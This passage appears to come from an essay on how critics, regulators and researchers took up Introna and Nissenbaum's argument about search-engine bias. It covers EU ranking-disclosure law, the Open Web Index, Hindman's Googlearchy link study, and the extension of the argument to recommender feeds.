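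Granka wrote that the general principles of ranking were already in textbooks and that companies kept only the exact weights secret. Spammers and consultants had done plenty of damage with the general principles alone. She added that disclosure would erode competition, because companies could copy the best formula, and a site that ranked badly on one engine would then rank badly on all of them. Introna and Nissenbaum had expected the opposite, that informed seekers would make engines compete harder. Both effects are possible, and which is larger probably depends on how much a company has to reveal. A company could warn seekers that its engine favours sites with many backlinks without giving a rival enough to copy. Granka accepted that partial disclosure could be useful for catching companies that secretly include paid results in the ordinary ranking.

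Introna and Nissenbaum thought disclosure would not be enough, since telling a guesthouse owner why a page ranks low does not raise its rank. They therefore also called for public support for more inclusive search, including research on metasearch, which sends one query to several engines and combines the results. Metasearch could have made a significant difference in 1999, because the engines together covered far more of the Web than any one of them.

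Their third remedy was for designers to treat fairness as a goal, alongside speed and relevance. They gave no formula for this. One example would be to give new pages a chance at a visible position, as Pandey and colleagues did with jokes. Readers benefited too in that experiment, though Granka dismissed such schemes as adding random results for the sake of "diversity".

### What Europe has tried

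The European Union has since made a limited form of disclosure compulsory, mainly to protect businesses that depend on large platforms. Since July 2020, Article 5 of Regulation 2019/1150 has required search engines to publish the main parameters that determine their rankings, and the relative importance of those parameters, in plain language and where anyone can find them. The article deals with the spam objection by not requiring companies to reveal their algorithms, or anything that would with reasonable certainty let people manipulate results to deceive or harm consumers.

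Google's public description of its ranking shows how little such disclosure can tell seekers. Google lists factors such as the meaning of the query, the relevance and quality of the page, and the user's location, and explains that their weight varies from query to query. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why a particular page about harmoniums is on the fourth screen. It also doesn't describe which types of site tend to lose, which is what Introna and Nissenbaum most wanted seekers to know. In a 2023 review, the European Commission found that low awareness and poor compliance were limiting the regulation's effect. In November 2025 it proposed repealing most of the regulation because newer laws covered much of the same ground.

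One of those laws is the Digital Services Act. Its Article 27 extends disclosure to recommender systems, which select items for people who haven't typed a query. Online platforms must set out the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, which few people read. A platform that offers several ways of ordering its feed must also let users switch between them easily. This second rule is more practical, because a list of parameters rarely changes what users can do. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling under the Act in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a lasting choice of a feed that isn't based on profiling. Until then, the apps had kept switching people back to one that was.

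Europe has also put public money into the Open Web Index, a shared index that other organizations can use to build search engines without crawling the Web themselves. A group of 14 research institutes, computing centres and other partners began work on it in September 2022 with €8.5 million from the EU, roughly what Google was paying for default positions every three hours. They opened a first version to researchers and developers in June 2025. A shared index addresses the obstacle Granka acknowledged, the cost of getting started, and lets several engines rank the same pages by different rules.

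However, the defaults and habits that keep people from trying Bing would also keep them from trying an engine built on a shared index. The index's operators would also have to decide which pages to crawl first. If they started with the pages that have the most backlinks, as Cho and colleagues suggested in 1998, a publicly funded index could leave out the same small sites as a commercial one.

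## How later critics applied the argument to gatekeeping and recommender systems

Newspaper editors decide which stories reach their readers, a role that media scholars call gatekeeping. Several writers who took up Introna and Nissenbaum's article saw search engines as the new gatekeepers of politics. They asked whether someone who put up a site about abortion or gun control could expect anybody to read it.

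### Which political sites people can find

The political scientist Matthew Hindman studied this with Kostas Tsioutsiouliklis and Judy Johnson of NEC's research laboratories. They presented their results in 2003 under the name "Googlearchy". Hindman describes their method in *Voice, Equality, and the Internet* (2007), a draft of the book later published as *The Myth of Digital Democracy*.

They chose six topics: abortion, gun control, the death penalty, Congress, the presidency and politics in general. For each topic they took 200 sites from Google's results and another 200 from Yahoo!'s directory, which gave them 12 starting lists. Crawlers followed links up to three steps from each list and downloaded about three million pages in all. A classifier trained on the starting sites then picked out the pages on the topic. When a person checked 500 of the pages it accepted, only nine were off topic.

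In nine of the 12 crawls, the top ten sites received more than half of the links. The Google crawl on gun control found 630 relevant sites. One received 39.2% of the links, and the top ten received 76.8%. General politics was the least concentrated topic, with 36.4% of links going to the top ten sites in one crawl and 44.0% in the other. These shares include links between pages of the same site, so a site with many pages could raise its own total. Hindman reports that excluding these links removed a large portion of the total but left the distribution just as lopsided in form.

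Link counts are only a proxy for readership. In separate data on visits by 60,000 Internet users, the correlation between a site's link count and its visits was 0.70, but it fell to 0.12 when the 500 most visited sites were excluded. Link counts are therefore good at identifying the most visited sites, but they hardly distinguish a small site with a modest readership from one with almost none.

Hindman defines Googlearchy as "the rule of the most heavily linked". The theory holds that links largely determine which sites people can find, that a few sites dominate every subject and every subdivision of it, and that this dominance reinforces itself. Opponents and supporters of legal abortion, for instance, each had their own small group of leading sites.

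Hindman cites Introna and Nissenbaum as an example of concern about a few companies dominating the search market. Their argument was somewhat different, since they thought that a dozen rivals could share the same bias. Hindman's evidence fits their argument better. He points to research in which PageRank and a competing link-based ranking method tended to put the same sites first, so another engine of this kind would add little variety.

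Hindman also observed that links in the crawls were as concentrated as anywhere else, even though many of the sites belonged to campaigners who were not trying to make money. This is harder to reconcile with Introna and Nissenbaum's argument. Hindman attributes the concentration to the size of the Web, which he says forces everyone to rely on a few well-known sources. If he is right, a search engine that ranked by links would still put the same sites at the top, even if it carried no advertising and published its rules in full.

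The traffic study by Fortunato and colleagues, which cites both Hindman's team and Introna and Nissenbaum, partly tested Googlearchy and found that search spread visits more evenly than the theory predicted. Hindman answered that the dispute was only about how much of the inequality to blame on search engines, and that nobody had shown that the inequality didn't exist. That is a fair answer if the question is whose voice gets heard. But Introna and Nissenbaum's argument also depends on how much of the inequality search engines cause, because they were asking search companies to change. A company can decide how much campaigners' links count, but it has little control over whom campaigners link to.

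### Google and democratic debate

The clearest case of direct influence is Diaz's Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Through the Google Goggles* (2005). Diaz calls the article "groundbreaking" and uses it as the main starting point for a study of Google. The company handled less than 5% of searches in 2000, but by 2003 more than three-quarters of American search traffic passed through it.

Diaz complained that the word "Google" never appears in the article and that Introna and Nissenbaum said too little about advertising and ownership. He therefore added the search company as a third party with its own interests, alongside people who search and those who want to be found. In a 1998 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Google's founders had themselves predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". According to the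 encyclopedia, Diaz later found that Google had turned down advertisements from some groups that criticized its existing sponsors.

Diaz made a more important change to the idea of bias. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a critic must prove unfairness before calling a system biased. Diaz used the word "bias" neutrally and asked which preferences we want a search engine to have. He drew his answer from deliberative democracy, the theory that citizens should discuss public questions and hear a wide range of views before deciding them.

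Diaz's standard gives different results from Introna and Nissenbaum's. If the first ten results about the death penalty all take the same side, voters are worse off even if every site deserved its ranking. The family with two rooms to let in Fiji has a much weaker claim to be found, because a tourist overlooking a guesthouse does little harm to democracy. Diaz's standard is easier to defend but covers far fewer searches.

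Diaz also thought that Introna and Nissenbaum were too ready to see the Web as democratic. This criticism is only partly fair, because they presented a Web open to everybody as an ideal and complained that search engines were failing it. But Hindman's link counts suggest that the Web fell short of this ideal for other reasons too.

### Secrecy, relevance and representation

*The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale, focuses on secrecy in finance, credit scoring and search. Pasquale argued that companies learn more and more about people while the law lets them hide their methods as trade secrets. Introna and Nissenbaum had wanted companies to publish their rules, which raised the objection that spammers would exploit them. Pasquale's alternative, "qualified transparency", would let regulators or independent experts inspect a system in confidence. This would keep the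 rules from spammers but also from users, so it gives up the hope that better-informed users would choose better engines.

Gillespie (2014), in *The Relevance of Algorithms*, extended the discussion from search engines to social media and recommendations. His first topic, "patterns of inclusion", closely resembles Introna and Nissenbaum's account of indexing. In one of his examples, from 2009, more than 57,000 gay-friendly books vanished from Amazon's sales rankings. Someone had mistakenly classified them as "adult", and Amazon's ranking software ignored adult books. The error exposed a rule that few customers or authors could have known about.

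The resemblance doesn't prove that Introna and Nissenbaum influenced Gillespie, since he draws on other writers in that part of the chapter. He does cite them in a later article (Gillespie 2017), in a list of works on algorithmic bias that also includes Noble and Pasquale. The citation shows that "Shaping the Web" had become a standard reference, but not that it influenced the other works on the list.

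Gillespie's most useful addition is his argument that no independent measure of relevance exists, so engineers adjust the software until the results look right to them. He is replying to search companies, which often defend a ranking by saying that it puts the most relevant pages first. His argument is most persuasive for queries like "gun control", where people disagree about what a good answer would contain. It matters less for a query about a post office's opening hours, because a wrong answer is easy to recognize.

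Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) changed the question more than any of these works. Her best-known example is a search for "black girls", which in 2011 returned pornography on Google's first page. The problem doesn't fit Introna and Nissenbaum's two groups, people who search and people who want their sites found, because the girls were the subject of the results. They were not necessarily searching and had no site to promote. Giving small pornographic sites a fairer chance against large ones would have satisfied one reading of the 2000 article, but it would not have helped the girls.

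Noble's concern depends on a premise Introna and Nissenbaum didn't supply, that a ranking can wrong the people it depicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her claim that search results "structure knowledge" in a society. If many people treat the first page as a summary of what is known about a group, a degrading first page does harm even when it accurately reflects what other users click on.

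Philosophers' references have changed accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2018 entry cited Introna and Nissenbaum when discussing the assumption that search is neutral, but the revised entry cites Noble there instead. It still calls the 2000 article "early and influential" and uses it as a main source for one of its three senses of search engine bias, the systematic favouring of some sites over others. The other two senses are values built into the design and a lack of objective criteria. The entry discusses the article under the heading "The Manipulation of Search Results", a poor fit because Introna and Nissenbaum thought much of the bias was accidental.

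### Measuring what voters see

These arguments rest on claims about what people see, and researchers have increasingly tried to check them. One approach is to change a ranking and measure the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, published in 2015, in which rankings that favoured one candidate swayed undecided voters. The experiments show that a biased ranking could matter in a close election. Finding out whether any real search engine favours a candidate requires a different method, an audit, in which researchers collect the results that a working system gives.

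Audits became harder once engines began to tailor results to the user. In 1999 a researcher could run a query and assume everybody else would get the same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got investment information first and the other got news of the spill.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman welcomed personalized rankings. According to the encyclopedia, he thought they would end the "winner takes all" effect, because a query would have many top results instead of one. The activist Eli Pariser feared that they would confine people to their own opinions. Both assumed that different people would get substantially different lists.

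*More of the same* tested that assumption with 1,598 people in the United States who differed in politics, location and background. They searched for topics in the news on Google, Google News, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and the platforms largely recommended similar sources to people with different views. This is reassuring for anyone worried about Pariser's bubbles, but it also means that personalization had not helped smaller publishers as Goldman had hoped. However, the participants typed in queries about the news, and feeds that recommend stories without a query may produce different results.

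### From search results to feeds

Suppose the harmonium enthusiast now uploads repair videos to a platform such as YouTube. No crawler has to find them, which removes the first obstacle the enthusiast faced in 1999. But a platform can host a video and still exclude it from recommendations. Gillespie mentions that YouTube kept suggestive videos off its most-watched lists and the home page it showed new users. This kind of exclusion is harder to notice than a missing index entry, because anyone who searches for the video by name will find it.

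The lack of a query makes a bigger difference. Simulations by Fortunato and colleagues show how much queries help small sites. If each query matches one page in 1,000, the 1,000 pages with the highest PageRank all have about the same chance of a click, averaged over many queries. When one of these pages matches, on average fewer than one higher-ranked page also matches, so it is likely to appear near the top of the results. If every page matched every query, the most popular pages would keep their full advantage, as they would in a feed that knew nothing about its users.

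A recommender system can partly substitute a record of past behaviour for a query. If someone has watched several videos about reed organs, the system may well recommend a harmonium video next. A person who inherited a harmonium last week has no such history. They can type "harmonium repair" into a search engine, but on a feed they can only wait for a relevant video to appear. Gillespie argues more generally that a platform can use only what its records capture. Systems that recommend what similar users watched also have far more evidence about who likes a popular video than about who likes an obscure one, so popularity can affect which videos they recommend to a particular person.

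Feeds also rely more on engagement (what people watch, click on or share) than on links. This is fairer in one respect, because people who watch a video leave some evidence of interest even if they have no website to link from. But they can only respond to what the platform shows them.

Suppose a platform has shown a famous channel's video to 10,000 people, of whom 500 watched it to the end, and the harmonium video to 50, of whom five did. The famous video has 100 times as many completed viewings, but the harmonium video has a higher completion rate, 10% against 5%. However, a video that only 5% of people would finish has about a one in ten chance of doing this well with 50 viewers, so a system designed to be cautious might keep recommending the famous one. The enthusiast's prospects depend on which measure the platform uses and how many trial showings it gives newcomers, much as the jokes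 in Pandey and colleagues' experiment depended on being placed where readers might see them.

So the claim that the technology favours popular sources needs fresh evidence for each feed. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 American presidential election, recording the posts in their "For You" feeds. Among posts from accounts that the automated users didn't follow, a few very popular accounts supplied a disproportionate share. This held whatever the user's political leaning, though the inequality was greatest for right-leaning users. The feeds were still personalised, with left- and right-leaning users each seeing more from their own side. Automated accounts don't linger over posts or get bored as people do, so it is uncertain how closely their feeds match those of real voters.

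Introna and Nissenbaum's point about satisfied users applies even more strongly to recommender feeds, where users don't enter a query. The traveller looking for a room in Fiji at least knows what they wanted and can judge whether the results provided it. Someone scrolling through a feed hasn't asked for anything in particular, so they have even less reason to suspect that something is missing.

Introna and Nissenbaum's doubts about competition also apply to recommender systems, though for a different reason. A video maker who leaves a platform usually leaves an audience behind, and viewers who leave may lose touch with friends, whereas people who change search engines don't face these losses. Outsiders also have less data to work with. Hindman's team could count links by crawling public pages, but only the platform has data on how long people watched each video. This makes the confidential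 inspection Pasquale argued for more pressing than it was for search.

The appeal to the public good is the hardest part of the argument to apply to recommender systems. Introna and Nissenbaum could say that search companies stood between the public and a Web that belonged to no single firm. A feed mostly arranges material on its owner's platform, under terms that every contributor has accepted. A critic making the same objection to a feed would first have to show that a private platform has become a public space, perhaps because so much political argument now takes place there. That is plausible for a large social network during an election, but much less so for a service that recommends films.
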